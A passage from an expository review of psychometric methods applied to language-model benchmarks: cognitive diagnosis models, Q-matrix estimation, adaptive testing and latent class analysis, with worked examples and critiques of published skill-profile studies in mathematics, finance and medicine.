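In the third row, accuracy is much lower for whole profiles than for single skills because a profile counts as correct only if all 30 skills are right. If errors were independent, 98.2% accuracy per skill would give 0.982³⁰, or about 58% of whole profiles. Adding test takers hardly helps, since the algorithm still got 60.2% of whole profiles right with 1,000 of them instead of 3,000. More test takers make the item estimates more precise, but the evidence about a particular language model comes from its own answers.

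The real MATH data resemble this harder setting more than the easy one. With guessing and slipping both at 0.3, an answer to an item that needs a single skill moves the log-odds in the right direction by 0.34 on average. With the average rates that Liu and colleagues estimated for MATH, 0.15 for guessing and 0.47 for slipping, the average shift is 0.39 for a language model that has the skill and 0.31 for one that lacks it. The simulation and the MATH data also have similar numbers of items and skills. A rough guess is therefore that about 60% of MATH profiles are right on every skill. This is probably optimistic, because the simulated answers followed the DINA model exactly. Estimates for one skill, or averages over many language models, are more reliable than a complete profile of one language model.

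An average can also hide runs that failed completely. Gu and Xu ran their own version of the algorithm, which has no text-based prior, 200 times on simulated data with 1,000 test takers, 1,000 items and seven skills. In 188 runs it recovered every profile. The reported averages imply that in the other 12 it got almost no complete profiles right and only about half the individual skills, no better than chance. The algorithm may have got stuck or found the right skills in the wrong order. With 2,000 test takers and 2,000 items, all 200 runs were perfect. An analyst with one real dataset cannot tell from a single run whether it failed, so trying several starting points is as advisable here as with EM.

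A draft Q-matrix reduces the risk of swapped skills, but the algorithm can still change any entry, so a column may stop matching the skill it is named after. Gu and Xu used a stricter safeguard on a mathematics test taken by 1,010 Austrian fourth-graders. They chose nine items, one for each of nine skills, and did not let the algorithm change those rows of the Q-matrix. Each pupil saw only some of the items, which left 52% of the response matrix empty. Joint estimation handled the missing answers by summing the log-likelihood over the observed answers only.

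DINA can still estimate skill profiles correctly when the items follow another rule. Gu and Xu simulated G-DINA answers in which every main effect and interaction had the same size, then fitted DINA to them. With 1,000 test takers, 1,000 items and seven skills, the estimated profiles were correct, but 8.4% of the Q-matrix rows were wrong. They then treated the estimated profiles as known and used regression to find which skills predicted success on each item, which reduced the wrong rows to 1.1%. The regression takes little computation and can be used to check a Q-matrix, provided the test is long enough for the first step to estimate the profiles correctly.

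### What the consistency theorem promises

Liu and colleagues also cite a theorem by Gu and Xu about what happens as the numbers of test takers and items grow without limit. The number of skills may grow too, but more slowly. The share of test takers with a wrong profile and the share of items with a wrong Q-matrix row then both shrink to zero, if the order of the skills is ignored. When the number of skills is fixed and test takers who have a skill differ clearly enough from those who don't, the bound on these errors is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of items, so quadrupling the length of the test about halves the bound.

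The assumptions, in words, are these:

- The answers follow the response model, and are independent once the profiles are known.
- No item is so easy or so hard that its success rate gets too close to 1 or 0.
- Having the required skills raises the chance of success by an amount that does not vanish too quickly as the test grows.
- Every skill has enough items that need it alone, and no item needs more than some fixed number of skills.
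- Every possible profile occurs in the sample, and none is far rarer than it would be if all were equally common.
- The number of items does not grow too fast compared with the number of test takers.

The assumption about profiles cannot hold for the MATH data, which have far fewer language models than possible profiles. The theorem's bound on errors in the Q-matrix divides by the share of the rarest profile, so with 28 skills it is too loose to rule out errors in every row. The simulations suggest that this assumption is stronger than the method needs. The algorithm did well with 30 skills, even though they allow over a billion profiles and each simulated sample could contain at most 3,000 of them.

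Gu and Xu also proved their result only for the values that maximise the joint likelihood exactly. They left the behaviour of the algorithm that searches for those values to future work, and the 12 failed runs show why that behaviour matters. For a leaderboard of today's size, the simulations are better evidence than the theorem, and a simulation with correlated skills and related test takers would be better still.

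### Other ways to fit a profile

Neural CDMs avoid the $2^K$ problem by representing mastery of each skill as a number between 0 and 1. The analyst can then compute how a small change in each number would affect the fit, and improve all the numbers together by gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network. Arda and colleagues fitted their model this way in about three hours on one graphics card. They set aside a tenth of the training answers and kept the version of the model that predicted those answers best, which guards against fitting noise.

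In *Fine-grained evaluation of large language models in medicine*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested far fewer language models, 41 in total, on 2,809 questions from 22 medical fields. They used a weighted version of the distance method, in which each question's weight is $1/[p(1-p)]$, where $p$ is the share of models that got it right. The weight would be infinite for a question that every model got right or every model got wrong, so they put in the value 0.0001, which makes the weight about 10,000. A question that half the models got right has a weight of 4.

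This gives the most influence to questions that do not distinguish between the language models. A single question on liver disorders that all 41 failed could outweigh the other 14 in that field and cause every language model to be classified as lacking the skill. Zheng and colleagues found that none of the 41 had mastered liver disorders and that all had mastered 15 other fields. The weights may be part of the reason, which would be easy to check by refitting without the questions that every language model got right or every one got wrong.

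### Scoring a new language model

After fitting a response model, an analyst can keep its item parameters fixed and estimate only the profile of a newly released language model. Psychometricians call this scoring, and the calculation for U at the start of this section was an example. Scoring can also work with a small sample of questions, which saves money. *Leveraging computerized adaptive testing for cost-effective evaluation of large language models* reports that one full run on a large medical benchmark can cost over $1,000.

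With few answers and many skills, most skills get no direct evidence, and the prior has to fill in the rest. Arda and colleagues fitted their neural CDM to 3,048 language models and summarised the resulting profiles as a bell-shaped distribution in 100 dimensions, one for each skill. It has a mean profile $\mu$ and a table $\Sigma$ of how the skills vary together. To score a new language model, they look for the profile $r$ (on an unbounded scale that a logistic curve converts to values between 0 and 1) that minimises

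$$-\ln P(x\mid r)+\tfrac12\,(r-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(r-\mu).$$

The first term penalises a poor fit to the answers and the second penalises an unusual profile. Because $\Sigma$ includes correlations, an answer about one skill also shifts the estimates of the others. If two skills vary equally and correlate at 0.8, evidence that raises the estimate of the first by one unit raises the estimate of the second by 0.8, even if the language model has answered no questions on the second skill. This is a sensible guess for a typical language model, but it will hide the uneven profiles that a diagnosis is supposed to find.

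### Choosing the next question

Computerized adaptive testing uses the answers so far to pick the next question. Arda and colleagues choose the unused item with the highest value of

$$p_j(1-p_j)\times(\text{number of skills item } j \text{ needs}),$$

where $p_j$ is the predicted chance of a right answer. The first factor is largest when the outcome is a toss-up. The second favours items that test several skills at once.

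The skill count is a crude measure of information. Suppose the four profiles had equal priors, and U has taken only item 1 of the toy test and answered it correctly. The predicted chance of success is 0.55 on item 2 and 0.49 on item 3. Under the rule, item 2 has a value of 0.25 and item 3, which needs two skills, has a value of 0.50. But the expected reduction in uncertainty about U's profile is 0.40 bits from item 2 and 0.38 bits from item 3, so item 3 scores much higher under the rule even though it is, if anything, slightly less useful.

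It still works fairly well in practice. Arda and colleagues scored 200 language models that were not used in the fitting, choosing questions from a pool of 7,618, and then predicted each model's accuracy on separate questions from the five benchmarks. The errors below are average absolute differences between predicted and actual accuracy, so 0.061 means about six percentage points. The "simple count" predicts accuracy from the share of correct answers on randomly chosen questions from each benchmark.

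| Answers used | Error, random questions | Error, adaptive questions | Error, simple count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.095 | 0.095 | 0.095 |
| 10 | 0.082 | 0.068 | 0.218 |
| 20 | 0.075 | 0.061 | 0.217 |
| 100 | 0.061 | 0.053 | 0.107 |
| 500 | 0.049 | 0.046 | 0.052 |

Answers to 20 adaptively chosen questions give estimates as accurate as answers to 100 random ones. Using all 7,618 answers gives an error of 0.042, so the first 20 achieve almost two thirds of the possible improvement. The simple count is a weak baseline for small samples because 20 random questions include only one or two from the smaller benchmarks. The count for those is therefore often 0% or 100%, while the fitted model can also use its prior. Adjusting the counts towards the average language model's results would make the comparison fairer.

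An inaccurate skill profile can still predict benchmark scores well. Arda and colleagues also compared the profiles from a few answers with profiles from the whole pool, by correlating the two sets of estimates for each skill across the 200 language models. The average correlation was 0.42 after 20 adaptively selected questions, 0.53 after 100 and 0.66 after 500. Twenty answers seem to be enough to estimate roughly how strong a language model is overall, but they provide much less information about which skills it is strong in. Twenty right/wrong answers carry at most 20 bits of information, so they could not determine which of 100 unrelated skills a model has mastered, even if it never guessed or slipped.

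Using a new language model's answers barely improved predictions for individual questions. The average AUC within a language model was 0.68 with no answers, when every new language model is assumed to have the same profile, and 0.69 with all 7,618 answers. The predictions worked almost entirely because some questions are easier than others.

An analyst who wants a usable yes/no profile should therefore plan for several questions per skill. On the toy test, starting from even odds and using single-skill items with a slip probability of 0.1, two right answers in a row raise the probability of mastery above 0.9, and two wrong ones lower it below 0.1. With a slip probability of 0.47, reaching the same thresholds takes three right answers or five wrong ones. For 28 skills, that means 84 to 140 questions, even if a model's answers on each skill are all right or all wrong.

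### Adaptive testing with a single ability

Someone who only wants to know how strong a language model is can use adaptive testing without a CDM. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, fitted two-parameter IRT to the answers of 102 language models, separately for each of six benchmarks. They then used it to follow six other language models during training. Their rule picks the item with the highest Fisher information,

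$$a_j^2\,p_j(1-p_j),$$

which also rewards uncertainty about the answer but multiplies it by the square of the item's discrimination.

Hofmann and colleagues checked their results by using one benchmark to predict how a language model would rank on another benchmark of the same ability. With ten random questions, ranking by accuracy was off by 20.0 places on average. Replacing accuracy with an IRT ability estimate reduced this error to 14.1 places, and also choosing the questions adaptively reduced it to 10.1. With 500 questions, the gap between accuracy and the adaptive IRT method was only 0.8 places. IRT with several abilities did worse.

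The discrimination term also helps the rule avoid questions with wrong answer keys, because these usually discriminate poorly. In tests of 100 questions from MMLU, random selection included 0.75 mislabelled questions on average, compared with 0.01 for adaptive selection. Arda and colleagues' rule leaves discrimination out, so it could favour a faulty question whose answers look like coin tosses, since the predicted chance of a correct answer is near one half.

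Adaptive tests can also stop early. Hofmann and colleagues ended a test once the standard error of the ability estimate was smaller than the average gap between neighbours on the leaderboard. For one language model, the test took about 20 questions early in training and more than 80 midway through training. A test based on a CDM could use a similar rule and stop testing a skill once the probability of mastery falls below 0.1 or rises above 0.9.

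However, fixed item parameters go out of date. Hofmann and colleagues point out that every question no earlier language model could answer gets the same maximum difficulty. An adaptive test soon gives these questions to a stronger new model, but the equal difficulty values don't show which of them are harder. In a CDM fitted to the same old answers, the new model may appear to have every skill. When it has answered only a few questions, the prior also pulls its estimate towards the average of the older, weaker models.

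Arda and colleagues' test does not show how serious this would be, because their 200 newcomers came from the same collection as the other 3,048, and some may be fine-tunes of the same base models. A harder test would be to fit the response model to language models released before a cutoff date and score those released later. For regular use, Hofmann and colleagues recommend updating the item parameters as new results come in.

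## What skill profiles of language models have shown

Researchers have published skill profiles of language models in mathematics, finance and medicine. The broad patterns are mostly believable, but the finer ones often rest on a few questions or on data that need checking.

### Twenty-eight mathematical skills

Liu and colleagues averaged the estimated probability of mastery for each of their 28 skills over all the language models in their MATH data. The average was lowest for modular arithmetic, or calculating with remainders (0.31), and highest for integer constraints and for common divisors and multiples (both 0.50). It was 0.35 for circles and angles and 0.39 for solving equations.

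They conclude that language models are better at structured algebra and rule-based reasoning than at geometric or combinatorial problems. The ranking fits this conclusion poorly, because modular arithmetic and equations follow clear rules but are near the bottom, while the triangle inequality, a topic in geometry, is near the top at 0.49. A skill's average also depends on how hard its problems are. If the problems about common divisors had been harder, fewer language models would probably have been judged to have that skill.

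Skill labels are only a rough guide to success in these data, where the average success rate is 53% with all the required skills and 15% without them. If these rates held for every problem, the overall success rate of 26% would mean that models had all the required skills in about 29% of cases. Those cases would contribute about 15 of the 26 percentage points (0.29 × 0.53), and models that supposedly lack a skill would contribute the other 11 (0.71 × 0.15), or about 40% of all right answers. These are unlikely to be lucky guesses, because MATH asks for a written answer instead of a multiple-choice selection. Some of these models probably have part of a skill or solve the problem in a way that the Q-matrix does not list.

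The slipping rates also follow difficulty closely, with a correlation of −0.88 with the items' success rates. DINA has no separate term for difficulty, so a hard problem looks like one on which skilled models often slip. If two language models both count as having the skill, the yes/no profile therefore cannot distinguish one that solves nearly all the modular arithmetic problems from one that solves only the easier ones.

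Liu and colleagues also averaged the profiles by base model. Qwen derivatives mostly average between 0.55 and 0.75 across the skills, while those of Gemma, Llama, Phi, Yi, Mistral and Mixtral mostly average between 0.25 and 0.45. This is largely a difference in overall strength. DeepSeek derivatives, however, are above the general average on common divisors (0.58 against 0.50) and far below it on vector operations (0.20 against 0.47). A total score would not show this contrast. It is worth rechecking with corrected scores, because the leaderboard's old scoring program often failed to read DeepSeek's answers and mishandled some matrices.

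Newer generations have higher mastery in most families, but Llama is the exception. Llama 2 derivatives have an average accuracy of 28.5%, against 12.1% for Llama 3, 15.7% for Llama 3.1 and 11.9% for Llama 3.2. Liu and colleagues report this as a pattern within the family, but it plausibly comes from which fine-tunes are in the sample, because they removed every language model that scored below 5%. Suppose that 90 of 100 Llama 2 derivatives scored 3% and the other ten scored 28.5%. The true average would be 5.6%, but only the ten strong ones would remain in the sample. Incorrectly recorded base models could produce the same reversal. Anyone with the data could start by checking where the highest-scoring "Llama 2" entries came from.

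### Seventy financial concepts

Kuang and colleagues put their 210 questions to 30 language models in Chinese and collected ten answers to each. These are a few of the results, with mastery again meaning a fitted value above 0.9:

| Language model | Concepts mastered (of 70) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4 | 40 | 0.63 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 39 | 0.77 |
| Doubao-1.5-Pro-256k | 34 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33 | 0.84 |
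| CFGPT2-7B | 19 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 11 | 0.57 |

Across all 30, the two columns correlate at about 0.89, but some rows are hard to explain. GLM-4 has the most mastered concepts, yet its accuracy is 21 points below Doubao's. If it got 90% of the questions on its 40 mastered concepts right, it would have got only 27% right on the other 30, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. For CFGPT2, a financial model, the same calculation leaves 19% for the remaining concepts, which is worse than guessing. The partly arbitrary scale of the mastery values is a more likely explanation than such uneven knowledge, and it makes the 0.9 threshold a poor guide to what a language model knows.

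The main finding is that language models with similar totals can have different strengths. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Doubao both scored 0.84, but Gemini was stronger on contingencies and leases, and Doubao on investment decisions, financing decisions and working capital. Three questions per concept are weak evidence for such differences. If two language models each had an 84% chance of getting any question right, each would get all three right on about 59% of the concepts. On about 34 of the 70 concepts, one would have a perfect score and the other would not, by luck alone. This calculation overstates the noise, because the two models tend to miss the same hard questions and averaging ten answers removes some of the luck. Averaging does not remove the luck of which three questions the annotators wrote. Doubao's advantage is more convincing than a gap on one concept would be, because its three concepts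 all belong to financial management and together have nine questions.

Kuang and colleagues offer a case study as evidence that the diagnosis is reliable. Their method found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet lacked two concepts, and the model had answered all six of the relevant questions wrong. But those six answers were part of the data they fitted, and counting the wrong answers for each concept would have revealed the same gap.

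Some apparent gaps may have little to do with accounting. Falcon-7B, which had little training in Chinese, mastered no concepts, but the Q-matrix has no column for reading Chinese. The prompt also asked for only the letter of the answer and capped the output at 64 tokens (word fragments), so the models had little room to write out calculations.

The clusters of similar language models are the paper's weakest result. The introduction pairs GPT-3.5 with DeepSeek-VL for their shared strengths in reporting and valuation, and FinGPT with Fin-Qwen for theirs in regulation and macroeconomics, but none of these four models is in the paper's list of evaluated models.

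### Twenty-two medical fields

Unlike the financial profiles, the medical profiles hardly differ from one another. Zheng and colleagues tested 41 language models on questions from a private bank for Chinese medical students, which the models were unlikely to have seen in training. Each model mastered between 17 and 20 of the 22 fields, and 35 models mastered 20. No model mastered liver disorders or the field that combines electrocardiograms, hypertension and lipids, so those 35 models all have the same profile.

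The published percentages also show that the other six differ little. Five lack radiology, two lack anaesthetics, two lack emergency medicine, one lacks pharmacology, and one lacks neuroscience. These 11 gaps are the only differences among all the profiles. Zheng and colleagues point out that only the stronger language models mastered radiology, but that field has just three questions.

The profiles also credit weak models with mastering implausibly many fields. Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, which has half a billion parameters and one of the lowest total scores, was classified as having mastered at least 17 fields, including cardiology and endocrinology. Zheng and colleagues cite the correlation of 0.69 between total score and number of fields mastered as evidence of validity. Because 35 models are tied at 20 fields, that correlation mostly reflects the gap between the six weaker models and the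 rest.

The most striking claim is that no model mastered two of the fields, liver disorders (15 questions) and ECG (48 questions). Zheng and colleagues recommend this kind of diagnosis to hospitals as a safety check. The best language model, OpenAI's o1, missed 261 of the 2,809 questions, so it could in principle have missed all 63 in these two fields. But the result may instead be due to the weighting described earlier. Plain accuracy on those 63 questions would be a much safer basis for a hospital's decision.

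### Thirty-five mathematical abilities

In *Beyond Scores*, Zhang and colleagues tested 41 language models, from Qwen2.5-0.5B to GPT-5.1, on 2,599 questions from three mathematics benchmarks. They list 22 areas of knowledge, such as number theory, and 13 thinking processes, such as diagnosing errors. They focus on validating the method and don't discuss the strengths of individual models.

Their best evidence comes from estimating each ability separately on each benchmark and checking whether the language models came out in a similar order. Across the 19 abilities with more than ten questions on all three benchmarks, the median rank correlation was 0.66, and 14 had correlations above 0.5 for every pair of benchmarks. So the estimates carry over to new questions to some extent. But with such a wide range of models, overall strength alone would produce a similar order on almost any two mathematics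 tests.

They also found that estimated abilities usually agree with accuracy on the related questions. For 18 abilities, the correlation was above 0.7 on at least two benchmarks. This is a weaker test because the ability estimates and the accuracy scores come from the same answers.

The number 35 is misleading. Six of the 13 thinking processes have at most five questions each across all three benchmarks, and two of those have none. One of these two is "procedure execution", or carrying out computational steps accurately. Mathematics questions require this, so its absence reflects how the questions were labelled. In contrast, "synthesis and evaluation" applies to about 60% of the questions, so a language model's score on it can hardly differ much from its total score.

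Zhang and colleagues repeated the analysis in other subjects. The correlation between estimated ability and accuracy exceeded 0.5 for all 27 abilities in physics, 48 of 58 in chemistry and 10 of 12 in computer science.

### Before and after instruction tuning

Arda and colleagues used skill profiles to study the effect of instruction tuning by comparing 81 base models with their instruction-tuned versions. A base model has only learned to continue text, and instruction tuning trains it further to respond to requests. This design is better than comparing model families because the two models in each pair share a size, an architecture and most of their training data.

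Average mastery rose by more than 0.01 on 38 of the 100 skills and fell by more than 0.01 on 36. To find out which changes were larger than chance would produce, Arda and colleagues tested each skill separately. A hundred tests at the usual 5% level would give about five false alarms, so they lowered the threshold to 0.05%. Fourteen changes met this threshold, 11 gains and three losses. Most of the gains were in following instructions, such as keeping to a word count. The three losses were at most 0.06.

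Skills that mainly come from the IFEval benchmark rose in every model family, by 0.126 on average. Skills from MuSR, a set of long reasoning puzzles told as stories, fell in every family. Changes in mathematics and science were close to zero or slightly negative for most families. Llama models gained on the widest range of skills, and Qwen models hardly changed.

The gain in following instructions is plausible because the training is meant to produce it. The losses on MuSR are less expected, and they are worth following up because they are consistent across families. But many of the 81 pairs come from the same few families and probably had similar tuning, so they are not independent experiments. Some of the other 86 skills may also have changed, since the threshold was strict.

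In a more exploratory analysis, Arda and colleagues examined which skills go together. They counted a language model as having mastered a skill if the response model predicted that it would answer more than half of the skill's questions correctly. Of the 55 language models that had mastered the combinatorics of dice rolls, 52 had also mastered divisibility rules for factorials, but only those 52 of the 167 that had mastered the divisibility rules had also mastered dice rolls. They found 1,031 such one-sided links between skills, compared with at most 51 when they shuffled each skill's mastery labels across the models.

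Arda and colleagues warn against reading this as a curriculum in which divisibility comes before dice. Differences in overall strength are a simpler explanation. If language models differed only in overall strength, those that had mastered a hard skill would nearly always have mastered the easier ones too. Shuffling can't rule this out because it removes differences in overall strength. The individual links are also sensitive to the mastery cut-off. After removing redundant links, Arda and colleagues had 304 left, but only 29 direct links appeared at all three cut-offs they tried (0.4, 0.5 and 0.6).

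### What accuracy by topic would have shown

Across the studies, language models differ most in overall strength. In Liu and colleagues' data, average mastery has a rank correlation of 0.96 with accuracy. The studies have few other findings in common, partly because each uses its own list of skills. None repeats another's finding about a particular skill.

Many of the findings would also have appeared in a plain table of accuracy by topic. When each question has one label, the direct evidence about a skill is the right and wrong answers under that label, and a CDM has no overlapping skills to separate. Kuang and colleagues designed their questions to have one label each. Zheng and colleagues allow up to three fields per question, but their counts add up to 2,856 labels for 2,809 questions, so fewer than 2% can have more than one. Arda and colleagues' questions average 1.5 skills. In *Beyond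 Scores*, the MATH500 questions average 2.9, so the response model has more skills to separate within each question.

| Finding | Would accuracy by topic show it? |
|---|---|
| Modular arithmetic is the weakest of 28 skills (Liu and colleagues) | Probably, with the same 28 clusters of problems; MATH's seven subjects are too broad |
| DeepSeek derivatives are weak on vectors (Liu and colleagues) | Probably, and with the same doubt about scoring |
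| Claude 3.5 Sonnet lacks two accounting concepts (Kuang and colleagues) | Yes, it got all six questions wrong |
| No language model has mastered liver disorders (Zheng and colleagues) | Unclear; plain accuracy might contradict it |
| Instruction tuning improves instruction following (Arda and colleagues) | Yes, IFEval scores would probably be enough |

Arda and colleagues made one such comparison by rebuilding their network of linked skills from plain accuracy, counting a skill as mastered if a language model got more than half of the questions on it right. This version put 1,325 pairs of skills in order. The version based on fitted profiles had the same order for 983 of them, a different order for one and no order for the rest. The simple count gave almost all the orderings that the response model did, as well as others.

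Liu and colleagues' result for solving equations is the best candidate for something a topic table would miss. Their algorithm added that skill to problems from many different clusters, so the average of 0.39 covers work across several topics, which no single row of a topic table does. But, as noted earlier, the skill with that name may actually measure general strength.

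## Finding hidden groups without a list of skills

A skill profile can be no better than the list of skills it is based on. Latent class analysis, the usual name for fitting a latent class model, does not need a list. It uses only the response matrix to estimate how large each hidden group is and how likely its members are to answer each item correctly. The analyst then has to work out what the groups mean.

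Suppose an analysis finds two equally large classes of language models on a three-item test, with these chances of a right answer:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Class 2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

One language model gets items 1 and 2 right and item 3 wrong. The chance of that pattern is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.576 in class 1 and 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.006 in class 2. Because the classes are equally large, the posterior probability that the model belongs to class 1 is 0.576/(0.576 + 0.006) = 0.99. That probability is 0.22 for a model that misses only item 2 and 0.07 for one that misses only item 1, although all three models have the same total score.

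The same method can group things other than language models. Transposing the matrix groups the items, for example into questions that most models answer correctly and questions that only a few do. An analyst can also group the outputs of a single system, such as its answers or its verdicts on other models' answers. These uses are easy to confuse, but only classes of language models show how one model differs from another.

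### Fitting the classes

With $N$ language models, $J$ items and $M$ classes, the analyst chooses the class shares and success chances that maximise the marginal log-likelihood $\ell$, the same quantity as for a CDM. The EM algorithm works as before, with classes replacing mastery profiles. In the M-step, the three language models' posteriors for class 1 add up to an expected 0.99 + 0.22 + 0.07 = 1.28 members. The two models that got item 1 right contribute 1.21 of that total, so the class's success chance on item 1 rises from 0.9 to 1.21/1.28 = 0.95.

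In a CDM, the Q-matrix ties the classes to particular skills. Without a Q-matrix, the result can depend heavily on the starting values. If both classes start with identical success chances, the E-step cannot separate them, so they stay identical in every later round. Analysts therefore run the fit from many random starting values, keep the solution with the highest likelihood, and check that several starts reach it.

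Song and Hong (2026), in *Latent Class Analysis of Digital Content Use Contexts in AI-Generated Synthetic Personas*, followed this routine on a million AI-generated descriptions of fictional Koreans. They recorded which of five ways of using digital content (viewing, sharing, gaming, reading and listening) each description mentioned. With 1,000 random starts, the best four-class solution turned up nine times and the best five-class solution only once, which suggests that the five-class solution may be unstable.

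Starting EM from random values is riskier when answers within a class depend on one another. In simulations of that situation, *A Tensor-EM Method for Large-Scale Latent Class Analysis with Binary Responses* (2021) found that EM could perform poorly from random starts but performed well from starting values computed by tensor decomposition. The decomposition uses how often respondents answer small sets of items correctly together.

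Comparing runs also requires matching their classes. Swapping the class names doesn't change the likelihood, so class 1 in one run may be class 2 in another. One remedy is to number the classes by size, as Xu, Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) mention in *Sparse Latent Class Analysis for Dichotomous Responses*.

### How many classes?

A model with $M$ classes has

$$(M-1)+MJ$$

free parameters, $M-1$ for the class shares and one success chance per class and item. Five yes/no indicators can produce 32 patterns, whose proportions must add up to 1, so the data supply 31 free numbers. A six-class model has 5 + 30 = 35 parameters. Many different sets of values would fit equally well, so Song and Hong ruled it out in advance. Five classes take 29 parameters, which leaves almost nothing with which to test the fit.

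The usual way to choose among the remaining models is the Bayesian information criterion,

$$\text{BIC}=-2\ell+(\text{number of parameters})\times\ln N,$$

where a lower value is better. These are Song and Hong's results, rounded:

| Classes | Parameters | Log-likelihood | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | −1,476,402 | 2,952,873 |
| 2 | 11 | −1,468,660 | 2,937,471 |
| 3 | 17 | −1,464,392 | 2,929,019 |
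| 4 | 23 | −1,463,994 | 2,928,306 |
| 5 | 29 | −1,463,979 | 2,928,358 |

The fifth class adds six parameters and raises the log-likelihood by 15. This is too small a rise for the Bayesian information criterion, whose penalty of $\ln 1{,}000{,}000\approx 13.8$ per parameter means the rise must exceed 41 (half of $6\times 13.8$). The Akaike criterion has a penalty of only 2 per parameter, so the rise needs to exceed only 6, and the criterion favours five classes.

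Analysts can also use significance tests to choose the number of classes, but the ordinary likelihood ratio test does not work here. Removing a class amounts to setting its share to zero, the lowest possible value, where the test's standard thresholds no longer hold. A bootstrap test instead simulates many datasets from the fitted model with fewer classes, fits both models to each, and counts how often the extra class improves the fit at least as much as it did in the real data. This is slow because every simulated dataset needs its own random starts. Song and Hong could not run the bootstrap test because their software did not support it for data summarised as pattern counts. They used an approximate test, which gave p < 0.001 for every added class, including the fifth, because a million records make almost any improvement significant.

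They had expected this and had set a rule before the analysis that an extra class had to show a new combination of activities. The fifth class did not meet this rule because it mainly split the largest class into descriptions that mentioned viewing more often and those that mentioned it less often.

A newer kind of test looks for patterns that the classes leave unexplained. *Goodness-of-Fit Tests for Latent Class Models with Ordinal Categorical Data* (Qing, 2026) subtracts the fitted probabilities of success from the actual scores, then divides each difference by its expected standard deviation and by $\sqrt{N}$. The largest singular value of the resulting matrix measures the strongest remaining pattern, and it should be no larger than about $1+\sqrt{J/N}$ if only noise is left. The analyst starts with one class and adds more until the value is close enough to that limit.

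For a matrix the size of Liu and colleagues' MATH data, with 2,765 language models and 903 items, the limit would be 1.57. However, Qing's proof requires $JM\ln(JM)/N$ to shrink towards zero, and with four classes that quantity would be about 10.7. The guarantee therefore suits a questionnaire with many respondents better than a benchmark. Neither this test nor the bootstrap can establish that classes exist, because both can reject a model for having too few classes even when the test takers differ along a continuous scale.

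### Steps on one scale

Classes often differ only in how much their members get right. Compare the two classes at the start of this section with these:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker class | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Stronger class | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The stronger class leads on every item by about 2.2 on the log-odds scale. One-parameter IRT would describe the two classes almost perfectly as two points 2.2 apart on its ability scale. Two-parameter IRT can reproduce any pair of classes whose profiles do not cross, by giving each item a suitable discrimination. The most common misreading of latent class analysis is to call such classes "types" of language model when they only divide a single ability into steps.

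An IRT model with a single ability and positive discriminations cannot produce class profiles that cross. In the opening example, class 1 had a 90% chance on item 1 and class 2 had 20%, but class 2 had the higher chance on item 3.

On a benchmark, BIC does not prevent a continuous spread of ability from being misread as separate groups. In a matrix of 2,765 language models by 903 items, an extra class adds 904 parameters and lowers BIC if it raises the log-likelihood by more than 3,582. Suppose that the models' accuracies are spread evenly between 10% and 40%, and that each model has the same chance of answering every item correctly. These models form no groups, yet dividing them at 25% would raise the log-likelihood by about 36,000, ten times the required amount, and further divisions could also lower BIC.

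Simulations of other clustering methods show the same effect. In *Community detection in subject-subject networks from psychometrics data*, Armanetti, Cecchetti and colleagues (2026) generated answers from a single population with one dominant trait. A clustering algorithm that compared the simulated people answer by answer split them into two groups along that trait. The researchers then developed corrections and tests for false groups, and applied them to 14 psychological questionnaires. Four questionnaires showed significant groups on all four tests, and another four did so on at most one test.

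Even a significant grouping can consist of steps from low to high. On a scale of belief in conspiracy theories, one of the four scales with the strongest evidence, 478 of 1,000 respondents formed a group that was below average on every item, and 288 formed a group that was above average on every item. The other 234 were mostly in between. This division may be real if few people hold moderate views, but a total score would convey nearly all of it.

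The classes in Song and Hong's persona study do cross. The reading-centred class is more likely to mention reading than the largest class (0.51 against 0.01), but less likely to mention viewing (0.00 against 0.38), which is nearly all the largest class mentions. Song and Hong still warn that their classes do not guarantee that discrete groups exist. The classes also depend on what the researchers recorded. When they counted only the names of specific services, mentions of listening almost vanished, and BIC was lowest with three classes.

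Some crossing will appear by chance. If two classes have 50 members each and one is truly ahead by ten percentage points on an item that about half of them get right, the estimates will show the wrong order about one time in six. Hundreds of such items would produce dozens of false reversals. A crossing is more believable if it recurs in a separate sample of language models and the reversed items have something in common.

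### Reading skills out of the classes

With ten classes and 903 items, an analyst would have to interpret 9,030 success chances, no two of them exactly equal. Sparse latent class methods simplify the table by letting several classes share the same success chance on an item. Xu and colleagues illustrate the result with this made-up example:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Item 6 |
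|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Class 2 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| Class 3 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| Class 4 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

Two hidden skills would explain the whole table. Class 2 has a skill that item 3 requires, class 3 has a skill that items 2 and 5 require, class 4 has both skills, and class 1 has neither. Items 1 and 4 require both skills, following DINA's all-or-nothing rule, while each skill helps separately on item 6. The analyst would have found something close to a Q-matrix without writing one, though the skills would still have no names.

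Xu and colleagues first fit an ordinary latent class model and choose the number of classes by BIC. Then, for each item, they merge the success chances of neighbouring classes and use a stricter version of BIC to decide when to stop. With ten classes, there are 115,975 ways to group the success chances on one item, but merging only neighbours requires just 45 comparisons. The method can simplify a good solution, but it starts from the classes that the ordinary analysis found, so if those classes are levels on a single scale, the simplified table of success chances will show levels on a single scale too.

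### Ability and class together

Mixture IRT separates level from pattern by giving each test taker both an ability and a class. For right/wrong answers, a simple version is

$$P(X_{ij}=1\mid\theta_i,\text{class }m)=\sigma\big(a_j(\theta_i-b_j)+\delta_{jm}\big).$$

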